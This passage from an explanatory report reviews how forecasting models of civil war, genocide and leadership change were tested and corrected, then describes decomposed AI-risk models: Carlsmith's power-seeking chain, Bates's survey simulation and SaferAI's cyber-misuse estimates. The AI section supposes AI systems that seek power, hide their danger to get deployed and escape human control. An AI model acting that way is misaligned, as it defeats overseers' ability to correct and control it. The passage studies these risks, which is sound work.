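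The two sides never agreed on a corrected number, though both thought researchers should judge models of war by their forecasts on new data. By 2004 the 1986–1989 data were no longer new, because anyone who proposed a better logistic regression could already know how the earlier models had done on them. Disputes from the 1990s would have been a fairer test, although the end of the Cold War might have made both models less accurate.

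### A random forest for civil war

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues made a similar claim for a different method in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2016). They reported that a random forest with 90 variables correctly predicted nine of 20 civil war onsets in new data, while several versions of logistic regression predicted none. Other researchers soon cited the result as evidence that random forests were better.

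In 2017 *Political Analysis*, the journal that had published the article, received two letters about technical problems with it, one from Yu Wang and the other from Neunhoeffer and Sternberg. In *Adventures in Replication* (2018), Gill, the journal's editor, describes the letters as completely independent of each other.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found two errors. First, Muchlinski and colleagues used cross-validation to tune their model, but then reported the model's fit to its training data as if it were accuracy on new data. To measure the effect, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg fitted the model to the years up to 1989. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43 on those years, but only 0.07 on 1990–2000. Guessing would score roughly 0.02, so the model still had some value, but far less than the training score suggested.

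The second error concerned the nine correct predictions. The new data lacked many of the variables that the model needed, so the model could not have produced forecasts for the new cases. According to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, the replication code randomly drew 737 probabilities from the model's predictions for the training data and assigned them to the new cases. They asked the corresponding author for further data or code that might explain this, but he could not supply any.

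Muchlinski and colleagues published revised code and stood by their conclusion. Their reply, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2019), pointed out that Wang had also found random forests to be better than logistic regression, even after making corrections. It also cited a study by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) with the same result. But all three teams had used the same filled-in dataset, so their agreement was weaker support than it seemed.

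### How filling in missing values gives away the answer

Historical data on poor and war-torn countries have many gaps. Most models need a value for every variable, so researchers often *impute* missing values (fill them in with estimates). This is harmless if the estimates for the test cases draw only on what a forecaster could have known. In an invented example of how it can go wrong, agricultural exports in the training data average 30% of national income in country-years when a war began and 10% in the others.

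1. The researcher puts the training and test cases into one table. Many of the test cases have no figure for agricultural exports.
2. An algorithm fills each gap with a value typical of similar cases. Because the table also records whether a war began, two cases count as more similar if they had the same outcome.
3. A test case in which a war began therefore gets a value near 30%, and a peaceful one gets a value near 10%.
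4. The researcher fits the forecasting model to the training data, where high agricultural exports go together with war.
5. The model forecasts war for the test cases near 30% and peace for those near 10%, and it is right about all of them.

| Test case | Outcome | Value filled in using the outcome | Value filled in from the training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | War | 30% | 11% |
| Q | Peace | 10% | 11% |

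The last column assumes that wars began in 5% of the training cases. With those values, the model makes the same prediction for P and Q, as it should, because nobody knows how much either country exported.

Kapoor and Narayanan found that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in their test data in this way. More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. Agricultural exports was one of the model's most important variables. Its recorded values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but its filled-in values for the two did not overlap.

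The leak also favoured the random forest over logistic regression. The algorithm gave most peaceful cases nearly the same value, and a random forest can learn to predict peace when a variable falls within one narrow range. Logistic regression cannot, because its forecast can only rise or only fall as the variable increases.

To measure how much this kind of leakage matters, Kapoor and Narayanan simulated 2,000 cases, half of them onsets, with a single predictor that was on average one standard deviation higher for onsets. No method can classify more than about 69% of such cases correctly in the long run. They deleted up to 95% of the predictor's values, filled them in with the same algorithm and tested a random forest. Its accuracy rose as they deleted more of the data, when it should have fallen.

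### Where the advantage of complex models went

Kapoor and Narayanan found this error during a wider review. They searched for papers on civil war prediction published between 2016 and May 2021 and found 15 that tested a model on held-out data. They could check the 12 that came with complete data and code. Four had errors, the same four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

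The table shows the best scores before and after correction. All are AUROCs except those from Kaufman and colleagues, which are the percentage of cases that each model classified correctly.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
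| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

Wang, like Colaresi and Mahmood, had reused training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in missing values. About half of the figures for agricultural exports in these data were estimates. In the outcome column, the version that Muchlinski and colleagues released also recorded 777 country-years as peaceful, although the original dataset had no entry for whether a civil war had begun in them.

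Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by including some predictors that revealed the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress according to another researcher's list. They also predicted whether a country was at war in a given year, which is much easier than predicting whether a war would begin. They compared their models with a baseline that always predicted peace, which was right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a better baseline, which predicts war wherever there was war the year before. It was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best complex model after correction.

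Three of the four failures trace back to a single error that was passed on with the data, so the four are not independent. The errors were in the papers with the most impressive results because leakage raises scores, especially those of flexible models. A large and unexpected improvement is therefore a reason to look for a leak.

Wang's paper also shows how much cross-validation can overstate a flexible model's performance. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leak but kept cross-validation, Wang's best model scored 0.82 and the best logistic regression 0.81. When they fitted the models to data from before 1988 and tested them on later years, Wang's model fell to 0.77 and logistic regression to 0.80.

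Complex models may still forecast civil war better than simple ones, despite these corrections. The corrected 0.64 is a poor guide to what a random forest can do, because it comes from data with 95% of the values missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend testing any model on such data. All four papers also used yearly data, mostly on slow-changing conditions. With monthly data on violence, some complex systems have beaten simple baselines, though by small margins.

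### Eleven onsets

The next dispute was about whether theory improves forecasts. Many forecasters had reduced the ICEWS data on political events to a few broad totals of conflict and cooperation. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis argued in *Forecasting Civil Wars* (2020) that such totals are too crude to capture theories of civil war. They used theory to choose more specific kinds of event, and reported that their "escalation" model forecast onsets better than several models that didn't use theory. Its AUROC for forecasts one month ahead was 0.85.

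Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found several mistakes in Blair and Sambanis's work and traced its main result to their use of a smoothed ROC curve. An ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. With few onsets, the curve looks like a staircase. Their smoothing method assumes that a model's scores for war and for peace each follow a bell-shaped distribution. With the unsmoothed curve, Blair and Sambanis's model no longer performed best.

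In *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) rejected the criticism. They denied that their model did worse than the alternatives and called the choice between the two kinds of curve a minor technical question.

The choice of curve could matter so much only because the test data had just 11 onsets in 15,744 rows. On the staircase curve, the AUROC is the average, over all onsets, of the share of stable cases that the model ranks below the onset, so each onset counts for 9% of the score. Blair and Sambanis's model was 0.03 ahead of one of its main rivals, and it would have lost that lead if it had ranked a single onset a third of the way further down the list.

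Kapoor and Narayanan kept the smooth curves and calculated how uncertain the scores were. The 95% confidence interval for the escalation model ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the intervals for its four rivals were almost the same. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the data cannot show which model is better, whichever curve is used. Blair and Sambanis had tried many versions of their model, but they tested them all on the same 11 onsets, so this could not reduce the uncertainty. Nine of the 12 papers that Kapoor and Narayanan checked gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests when comparing models.

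### What made the errors visible

Replication files mattered most in catching these errors. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg noticed the random probabilities only when they read the article and the code side by side, and they asked how a journal's reviewers could judge such work without the code. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that nobody could have found any of the four leaks by reading the papers. Three of the 15 papers they reviewed lacked complete files, so outsiders can't tell whether those papers contain similar errors.

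Errors can go unnoticed for years even when the files are open. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg noticed that the random forest's test data lacked variables, but their letter, Wang's letter and the published reply all missed the leak in how the gaps had been filled. Kapoor and Narayanan reported it about six years after the original article. By then, two more papers had the same leak because they used the shared dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a short form with each model, explaining how they kept training and test data apart, why each predictor is legitimate and why the test cases represent those the claim covers. The form would help readers see where errors are likely, but they would still need the files to check the answers.

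Overfitting was also easier to catch because researchers largely agreed on what had happened. Those who argued about the random forest used the same list of civil war onsets, so any difference in scores had to come from the models or how researchers tested them. If each team had used its own definition of war, the different definitions could have explained every failed replication.

Many of the critics also had a reason to look for faults. Beger and Ward, for example, had built some of the models that Blair and Sambanis considered too crude. But rivals may check only the parts they disagree with. Wang, who accepted that random forests were better, corrected the cross-validation but kept the flawed data.

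Finally, the critics needed data for a fair test, and a test period becomes less reliable as more models are tried on it. Suppose 20 teams try their models on the same 84 disputes, and each model would catch 15% of disputes in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will catch about 22% because of luck, and its developers will probably publish that figure. Real models make similar errors, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with every new attempt. Beck and colleagues tried to prevent this by looking at their last four years of data only once, but this didn't protect the results of anyone who used the same years later.

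Kapoor and Narayanan recommend contests in which a third party keeps the test data secret, but warn that contestants may then care only about the official score. The VIEWS competitions go further by testing forecasts on months that have not happened yet. But new test data on instability onsets accumulate slowly. The Task Force's later data have about two onsets a year, and at that rate it takes more than five years to collect even 11.

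## Did splitting the problem into parts improve instability forecasts?

Splitting the problem into parts has improved the accuracy of instability forecasts only slightly, at best. Direct comparisons are rare because researchers who build a model in parts usually test it against rival models, not against a one-piece version of the same model. But with a staged model, an analyst can see that a condition makes one step more likely and another less likely, and can update the model once the early steps have happened.

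### Separate models for civil wars and regime changes

Goldstone and colleagues found that one small model worked for every kind of instability, but they also estimated separate weights for civil war onsets and adverse regime change onsets.

| | All onsets | Civil wars | Adverse regime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of onsets | 117 | 65 | 49 |
| Onsets classified correctly | 80.3% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
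| Stable cases classified correctly | 81.8% | 81.0% | 87.8% |
| Odds ratio for factional partial democracy against full autocracy | 36.9 | 28.5 | 157 |
| Odds ratio for armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | 22.0 | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| Odds ratio for state-led discrimination | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

These percentages imply that the two separate models together classified 95 of 114 onsets correctly (83%), compared with 94 of 117 (80%) for the joint model. Even this small gain is probably partly overfitting, since Goldstone and colleagues scored all three models on the data used to fit them. Splitting also left fewer onsets for each model. The odds ratio of 157 has a confidence interval from 21 to 1,164, so the effect is large but its size is very uncertain.

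The weights differ more than the accuracy does. Discrimination, for example, matters for civil war but has no clear effect on adverse regime change. A government that only wants to know where trouble is likely can use the joint model, but one choosing between sending mediators and election monitors would need to know which kind of trouble to expect. Researchers still build both kinds of model. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents monthly forecasts for all regime breakdowns together and for four sub-types.

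### Genocide as a second stage

Genocide is too rare for most forecasting methods, but it nearly always follows some other kind of instability. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, a study the CIA commissioned, Harff (2003) therefore left out stable countries and asked why only some civil wars and regime collapses lead to genocide or politicide. Of the 126 such crises that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or politicide.

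Harff found six risk factors for genocide: a lot of political upheaval in the previous 15 years, an earlier genocide, autocratic rule, little foreign trade, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and an exclusionary ideology (one that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people). The table shows how the estimated probability of genocide rises with the number of factors present, and lists Harff's examples of countries in crisis at the time.

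| Risk factors present | Probability of genocide, given a crisis | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | |
| High upheaval and little trade | 11% | Colombia, India |
| The same, plus autocracy | 30% | |
| The same, plus a minority elite | 52% | Sierra Leone |
| The same, plus an earlier genocide | 79% | Rwanda, Burundi |
| All six | 90% | Iraq |

The higher figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 79%, for example, runs from 43% to 95%.

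With a threshold of 25%, Harff's model flagged 26 of the 35 genocides and raised 25 false alarms, so about half its warnings were correct, compared with 7% for the Task Force's model. More of its warnings were correct because the base rate was much higher, with 28% of the crises leading to genocide. It did not separate risky cases from safe ones any better, and it classified about 74% of cases correctly on the data used to fit it.

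But the model makes no forecast for a country that is still stable. To get one, an analyst also needs the probability that a crisis will begin. For example, two invented countries both have a history of upheaval and little foreign trade. Country A is a factional partial democracy in the top tenth of the Task Force's ranking, where the risk of a crisis beginning was about 11% a year. Country B is a full autocracy but otherwise the same, so its odds of a crisis beginning are 1/37 of Country A's.

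| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a crisis begins in a given year | 11% | 0.3% |
| Probability of genocide if a crisis begins | 11% | 30% |
| Probability of a crisis that leads to genocide | 1.2% | 0.1% |

While both countries are stable, A is about twelve times as dangerous as B. If a crisis then begins in both, B becomes nearly three times as dangerous as A. Autocracy makes a crisis less likely, but it makes genocide more likely once a crisis has begun. A simple one-stage model would give autocracy a single weight, so it would mix the two effects and could not show the reversal.

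### When does the probability apply?

The products in the last row are not the probability of genocide within a year, because a crisis can last for decades and the genocide may come at any point in it. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that Harff's article described the model's output in one place as the probability of genocide during a crisis and in another as the probability that genocide would begin within a year. Although 28% of the crises led to genocide, a genocide began after fewer than 3.5% of the crisis years. Anyone who read the model's probabilities as yearly would therefore predict about eight times too many genocides.

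Hazlett found a related problem in the choice of data. Harff had measured conditions one year before the killing began for crises that led to genocide, but around the start of the crisis for the others. A forecaster cannot do this, because it requires knowing in advance which crises will lead to genocide and when. Hazlett took all the measurements from the year before the crisis and refitted the model. The refitted model still identified 27 of 33 genocides with the 25% threshold, but an earlier genocide and a minority elite were no longer useful predictors. Organisations that monitor the risk of genocide had been using Harff's list of warning signs.

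Hazlett then built a model of the yearly probability of genocide during a crisis, which was much harder to predict. With a threshold of 10%, the model predicted 56% of the onsets, and only 14 of its 67 warnings were correct. Some of the other warnings were merely early. Eight of them were for Iraq, where the model predicted genocide every year from 1980 until one began in 1988.

The effect of war also changed direction. A crisis that starts with a civil war is more likely to include a genocide at some point than one that starts with a regime change. But in any single year of a crisis, genocide is less likely to begin if there is a war. Hazlett attributes the difference to the length of wars, since even a low yearly risk can add up to a high total over many years. The average crisis year with a war came about 12 years into the crisis, compared with three months for years without one.

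Later events have provided only a weak test of the model. Hazlett identified 18 crises that had begun since Harff's data ended, and none had led to genocide. The corrected version of Harff's model predicted 1.4 genocides among them. Even if its probabilities were right, there was about a one in four chance of no genocides. The mass killing in Darfur from 2003 did not count, because it was part of a Sudanese crisis that had begun in 1983 and had already included a genocide.

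### Forecasting both stages

A warning that has to wait for a crisis can come too late. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2014), in *Political Instabilty and Genocide in the Asia-Pacific*, give the example of East Pakistan in 1971, where the killing started soon after serious instability did. They also point out that over five years, many of the countries that become unstable will be ones that are stable today. Their model therefore covers all countries, in two steps:

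1. Estimate the probability that a country has a civil war, an ethnic war or a return to authoritarian rule.
2. Enter this probability into a second equation, together with other predictors, to estimate the probability of genocide.

The researchers used past genocides to estimate how much weight the second equation should give to the risk of instability, rather than simply multiplying two probabilities. They mainly used a Heckman probit, which fits two linked equations and allows for unmeasured causes that affect both. For example, if a secretive and violent security service made both instability and genocide more likely, the method could pick up some of this dependence even if the data contained no measure of the service.

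In a test on 1988–2003, the model identified 82% of genocide onsets and 79% of the country-years without one. *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide* (Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues, 2013), the same team's journal article, reports 91% and 79%. The test included only 11 onsets, so the two detection rates differ by a single genocide. False alarms are a bigger concern, because genocide begins in only about 0.5% of country-years. At that rate, even the better figures imply that only about one warning in 47 would be correct.

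The team also published a live forecast, a list of the 15 countries most at risk in 2011–2015. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), in *Genocide Forecasting*, compared it with three records of what happened. The Task Force's data contain two onsets in those years, in the Central African Republic in 2013 and in Iraq in 2014. Using data that ended in 2010, the team had ranked the Central African Republic first but had not listed Iraq. The AUROC was 0.96, though a score based on two onsets means little. The other two records contain more cases. The list included 33% of the cases in the United Nations' warnings (AUROC 0.86) and 44% of those in the assessments of Genocide Watch, a campaign group (AUROC 0.81).

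Goldsmith and Butcher also compared their list with the ones that Harff and Ted Robert Gurr had published for 2011, 2013 and 2015. The 2011 list covered only countries already in crisis. With each year counted separately, eight of Goldsmith and Butcher's 15 countries received a UN warning, compared with seven on Harff and Gurr's slightly longer lists. The difference is not statistically significant. Covering stable countries therefore does not seem to have made the forecasts worse, and it gave governments more time to act.

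This comparison does not show whether using two equations helped, because the lists differed in their predictors, length and period covered, as well as in how they treated instability. For 2016–2020, Goldsmith and Butcher published a single-equation model in which instability is one predictor among many. They expected it to perform about as well as their earlier forecasts.

### Moves between peace and war

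A staged model usually assumes that events follow one order, but armed conflict can calm down, flare up again or skip a stage. The three-state model that Hegre and colleagues used for their 2010–2050 forecasts allows for these paths. The invented figures below show how such a model works.

| State this year | No conflict next year | Minor conflict next year | Major conflict next year |
|---|---|---|---|
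| No conflict | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Minor conflict | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Major conflict | 5% | 25% | 70% |

A country at peace today could be in major conflict two years from now in any of three ways. It could stay at peace for a year and then enter major conflict directly (0.97 × 0.005 = 0.49%), pass through minor conflict first (0.025 × 0.10 = 0.25%), or enter major conflict in the first year and remain there (0.005 × 0.70 = 0.35%). The total is about 1.1%. An analyst who considered only gradual escalation through minor conflict would have found less than a quarter of the risk.

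The model's high AUROC before publication does not show that this kind of splitting made it more accurate, because a one-piece model can capture much of the same information by using last year's conflict as a predictor. But a one-piece model of conflict or peace cannot easily simulate a country's path over 40 years, including wars that grow, shrink and start again along the way.

The forecasts in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* rely on a different division. They use split-population models, which assume that there are two groups of countries: those where a leader could be removed by a coup or revolt, and those where this could not happen. The risk for a given month is

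P(removal) = P(country is at risk) × P(removal, given that it is at risk)

Nobody can observe which group a country belongs to. Suppose country C has a 50% chance of being at risk and, if it is, a 1% chance of a removal each month. For country D, the figures are 5% and 10%. Both countries have a 0.5% risk of a removal this month. If two years then pass without a removal, C's monthly risk falls only to 0.44%, while D's falls to 0.04%, because a country with a 10% monthly risk would probably have had a removal by then.

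The model can therefore estimate the two parts from how quickly risk falls during quiet periods, but only if its assumptions about those parts are correct. Risk may also fall because a leader has had time to arrest rivals or win over the army. A researcher can check the total risk against actual removals, but can't directly check whether the model has put countries into the right groups.

### Whether people will die, and how many

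Nearly all grid cells are peaceful in a typical month, so a model trained on all of them at once can easily fit the peaceful cells well while capturing little about what makes a conflict deadly.

For the 2023/24 VIEWS challenge, Mittermaier and colleagues used a hurdle model, which first asks whether anyone will die and then how many. A classifier estimates the probability *p* that at least one person will die. A second model, fitted only to cells and months with deaths, estimates how many people die when anyone does. The average forecast is then

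expected deaths = *p* × (expected deaths if there are any)

For a cell with a 5% chance of violence and an average of 40 deaths when violence occurs, this gives two deaths.

Mittermaier and colleagues give two reasons for the split. The conditions that start a conflict may differ from those that make it deadly, and the errors in the data differ too. News reports may miss an attack, or report it with the wrong number of deaths. The researchers also tuned each stage separately. Because some settings overfitted badly, they lowered a setting's score when its results differed greatly between the training data and held-out data.

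Two of the challenge's best-placed entries forecast in stages: Mittermaier and colleagues' hurdle model and Randahl and Vegelius's model of moves between states of conflict. But the hurdle model beat the best simple benchmark by less than 3%, and that lead may be due more to its algorithms or predictors than to the hurdle, since the benchmarks differed from it in all three.

Mittermaier and colleagues did directly test another way of splitting the problem, by region. They built one version of the model for the whole of Africa and the Middle East, one that combined separate models for each region, and one that mixed the two. The version with only regional models did slightly worse than the single model, and the mixture did about as well as the single model. Regional models should have an advantage if conflicts work differently in different regions, but each one had fewer conflicts to learn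 from, which likely explains the result. The researchers still see a use for regional models, which could draw on data that exist for only one part of the world.

### Averaging instead of splitting

In an ensemble, each model forecasts the whole outcome. If three models put the risk of a coup at 2%, 4% and 9%, their average is 5%. If the 9% forecast should have been 3%, the average should also have been 3%, so a forecast that was three times too high made the average about 1.7 times too high. In a chain of multiplied steps, an estimate three times too high at any one step would make the final result three times too high.

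Averaging models' forecasts has a fairly good record, including in the first VIEWS competition, and it means forecasters don't have to guess in advance which model will be best. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) used an ensemble to forecast adverse regime transitions, which have a base rate of about 4% over two years. They report good accuracy in test forecasts.

But Goldsmith and Butcher report that a single model predicted genocide better in their out-of-sample tests than Bayesian ensembles, which combine several techniques. This may be because models trained on the same few dozen genocides make similar mistakes.

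Forecasters can also use both approaches together. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* splits the problem within each of several split-population models, then averages their forecasts in an ensemble.

### Why the stages could be tested

Most of these staged models had a record of outcomes for each step, so researchers could count how many countries became unstable, how many crises led to genocide and how many people died in violent months. Hazlett's figures show how such counts can also be checked against each other. About 10% of country-years have instability under way, and fewer than 3.5% of those are followed by the onset of a genocide. Multiplying the two gives at most 0.35% a year, which is close to Hazlett's rate of about 0.4% for genocide onset across all country-years, given the rounding. A large gap would have meant an error in the definitions or the counts.

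Staging can also save work. Some of Harff's predictors, such as a regime's ideology, require researchers to read up on each country and make a judgement. Hazlett notes that a model limited to crises needs these data for only a tenth of all country-years. This depends on genocides almost never happening outside a crisis, which is partly a result of how crises are defined. Syria's killing of Muslim Brotherhood supporters in 1981–82 did not coincide with any crisis on the Task Force's list. Harff included it by treating the Brotherhood's rebellion as a revolutionary war, although it was below the Task Force's size threshold.

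Separate records also make it easier to find which part of a model is wrong. Hazlett could correct the timing of Harff's data, refit the model and see which warning signs no longer predicted genocide, without modeling how crises begin. If the only record had been a list of genocides, a forecast that was too high could have meant that crises were rarer than expected, less likely to lead to genocide, or both.

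## How are decomposed AI risk models built, and what do they estimate?

Analysts of AI catastrophe have no record of outcomes for the steps in their models, so they assign values to the steps using their own judgment, survey answers, or expert estimates tied to AI test scores. Their results are not directly comparable because the models estimate different things. One well-known model estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, another estimates the probability of one at any time after advanced AI exists, and a third estimates the yearly cost of particular cyberattacks.

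### A chain of six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith argues that such systems may seek power even if nobody wants them to, because power is useful for almost any goal. He split the path to catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

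| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
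| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six numbers are Carlsmith's judgments, which he described as subjective and highly unstable. He supports them with arguments rather than counts. On premise 4, for example, he points out that people do not have to use a technology that is hard to make safe. If nobody could build reliable aircraft, people would fly less rather than crash constantly. But people would have to notice the danger in time, and an AI system with the goal of being deployed would have a reason to hide it.

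Carlsmith gave a range of 0.1% to 40%, and about a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no published account of which premises had changed. Carlsmith must have raised the probability of at least one of the last four, because even certainty that the technology is coming (premises 1 and 2) brings the total to only 9.9%. The changes could still have been small, since raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh, such as from 40% to 46%, brings the total to 10%.

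Ten reviews of the report gave their own probabilities for the same premises, with totals ranging from far below 1% to well over 50%. Totals can differ this much even if no one holds an extreme view on any one premise. Someone who gives each of the six premises 89% gets a total of 50%, while someone who gives each 41% gets 0.5%. The reviewers were judging the same arguments, so the total depends heavily on who assigns the probabilities. Carlsmith argues that the format lets people see which premise they disagree about. Some critics object that splitting a claim into many premises makes the total too low.

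### A chain with uncertain inputs

Bates, an economist, wanted to know what happens to such a chain when the inputs are uncertain. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to a different question, with no deadline: if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented, how likely is it to escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe?

The inputs came from an online survey answered by 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average answers for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, averaging a similar 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the product was higher, at 29.6%. Most of the difference came from one step, whether a power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity. The average for that step was 76% among these 14 and 57% among all respondents.

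Bates then replaced the averages with random draws:

1. Pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other questions, usually ending up with answers from several people.
3. Multiply the answers.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.

About half of the resulting products were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. Their geometric mean, the 5,000th root of all the products multiplied together, was roughly 1.6%. Most were low because one low answer makes the whole product low, and later answers cannot raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise it.

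The essay presents 1.6% as its best estimate of the risk, but this figure depends on which average is used. If two equally believable simulations give risks of 0.1% and 40%, their geometric mean is 2%, but someone who doesn't know which is right faces a 20% chance of catastrophe, which is the ordinary average. Because Bates drew the answers independently, the ordinary average of all 5,000 products should be close to the original 18.7%.

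Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. In that problem, an average can mislead. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. The AI model averages probabilities instead, and the ordinary average of several equally believable probabilities is the right one to use for betting. Bates concedes that one could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the shape of the distribution.

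The shape of the distribution is the more useful result because it suggests that a funder should try to find out whether the risk is high or low before preparing for a moderate one. Bates identifies the disempowerment step as the most informative to study. But the distribution describes combinations of survey answers, not possible worlds. It also combines different people's answers as if they were unrelated, although someone who expects AI to be hard to make safe may also expect it to be hard to contain. Bates warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are related in this way. The result was also less striking with other inputs. When Bates used only the self-described experts' answers, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35–40% of the products were below 3%.

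### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Cybercrime happens every day, so a model of it can start from records of actual attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each covers one kind of attacker, target and method. They range from an amateur who uses phishing emails to redirect a company's invoices to a leading state's cyber unit that steals missile designs. The models do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They estimate expected harm in dollars per year:

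expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The invented figures below show how modest changes add up.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 26 | +30% |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% | +20% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | +10% |
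| Expected harm per year | $2.0 million | $4.1 million | +106% |

Murray and colleagues break the probability of success itself into steps. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any necessary tactic fails. In their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, an attacker without AI has a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges on the system, a 65% chance of moving through the network, an 80% chance of deploying the ransomware and about a 30% chance of being paid. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance that an attacker who has already got in and run malicious code collects a ransom.

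The researchers first estimated a baseline for each factor, assuming a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used police and government reports, security companies' figures, news coverage and case studies, and had an expert check each model. Even in this baseline, data and assumptions are hard to separate. To count ransomware groups, for example, they noted that LockBit, a criminal service that rents out ransomware, had 193 affiliates at its peak. They assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest services and 50 for each of five others, for a total of 700. They then assumed that a third of these were groups of about ten people, which gave roughly 200 groups. After narrowing this further, they settled on 10 as the most likely number of groups for this scenario, with a range from 1 to 40.

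To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers tied each factor to one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked what a factor's new value would be if an AI system could do a given task and all the easier ones.

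Real AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to convert their results into a cutoff on the difficulty ranking. The best system they knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. The rule is arbitrary, and its result does not reflect that the system had solved one of the hardest tasks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal for phishing.

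Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

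The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some expected AI to bring in new criminals. Others replied that the main barrier was not technical, since LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and another gave a value three times lower than the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline.

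**Simulated experts.** A human panel made the estimates for one of the nine models. The nine models need thousands of estimates in total, so for the other eight the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. They compared the two methods on the human panel's model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors together, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. If the human panel is more accurate, the results for the other eight models may be much too low.

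The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's range for each factor. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, gave a distribution of total harm. Unlike Bates, they never combined different people's answers in one draw, so if an expert was pessimistic about every factor, those estimates were never multiplied by a more optimistic expert's.

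Expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine models with the AI systems of late 2025. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI could already help research victims and write personalized emails. Expected harm was higher still with an AI system that could do nearly all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increases, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The results gave no clear sign that AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

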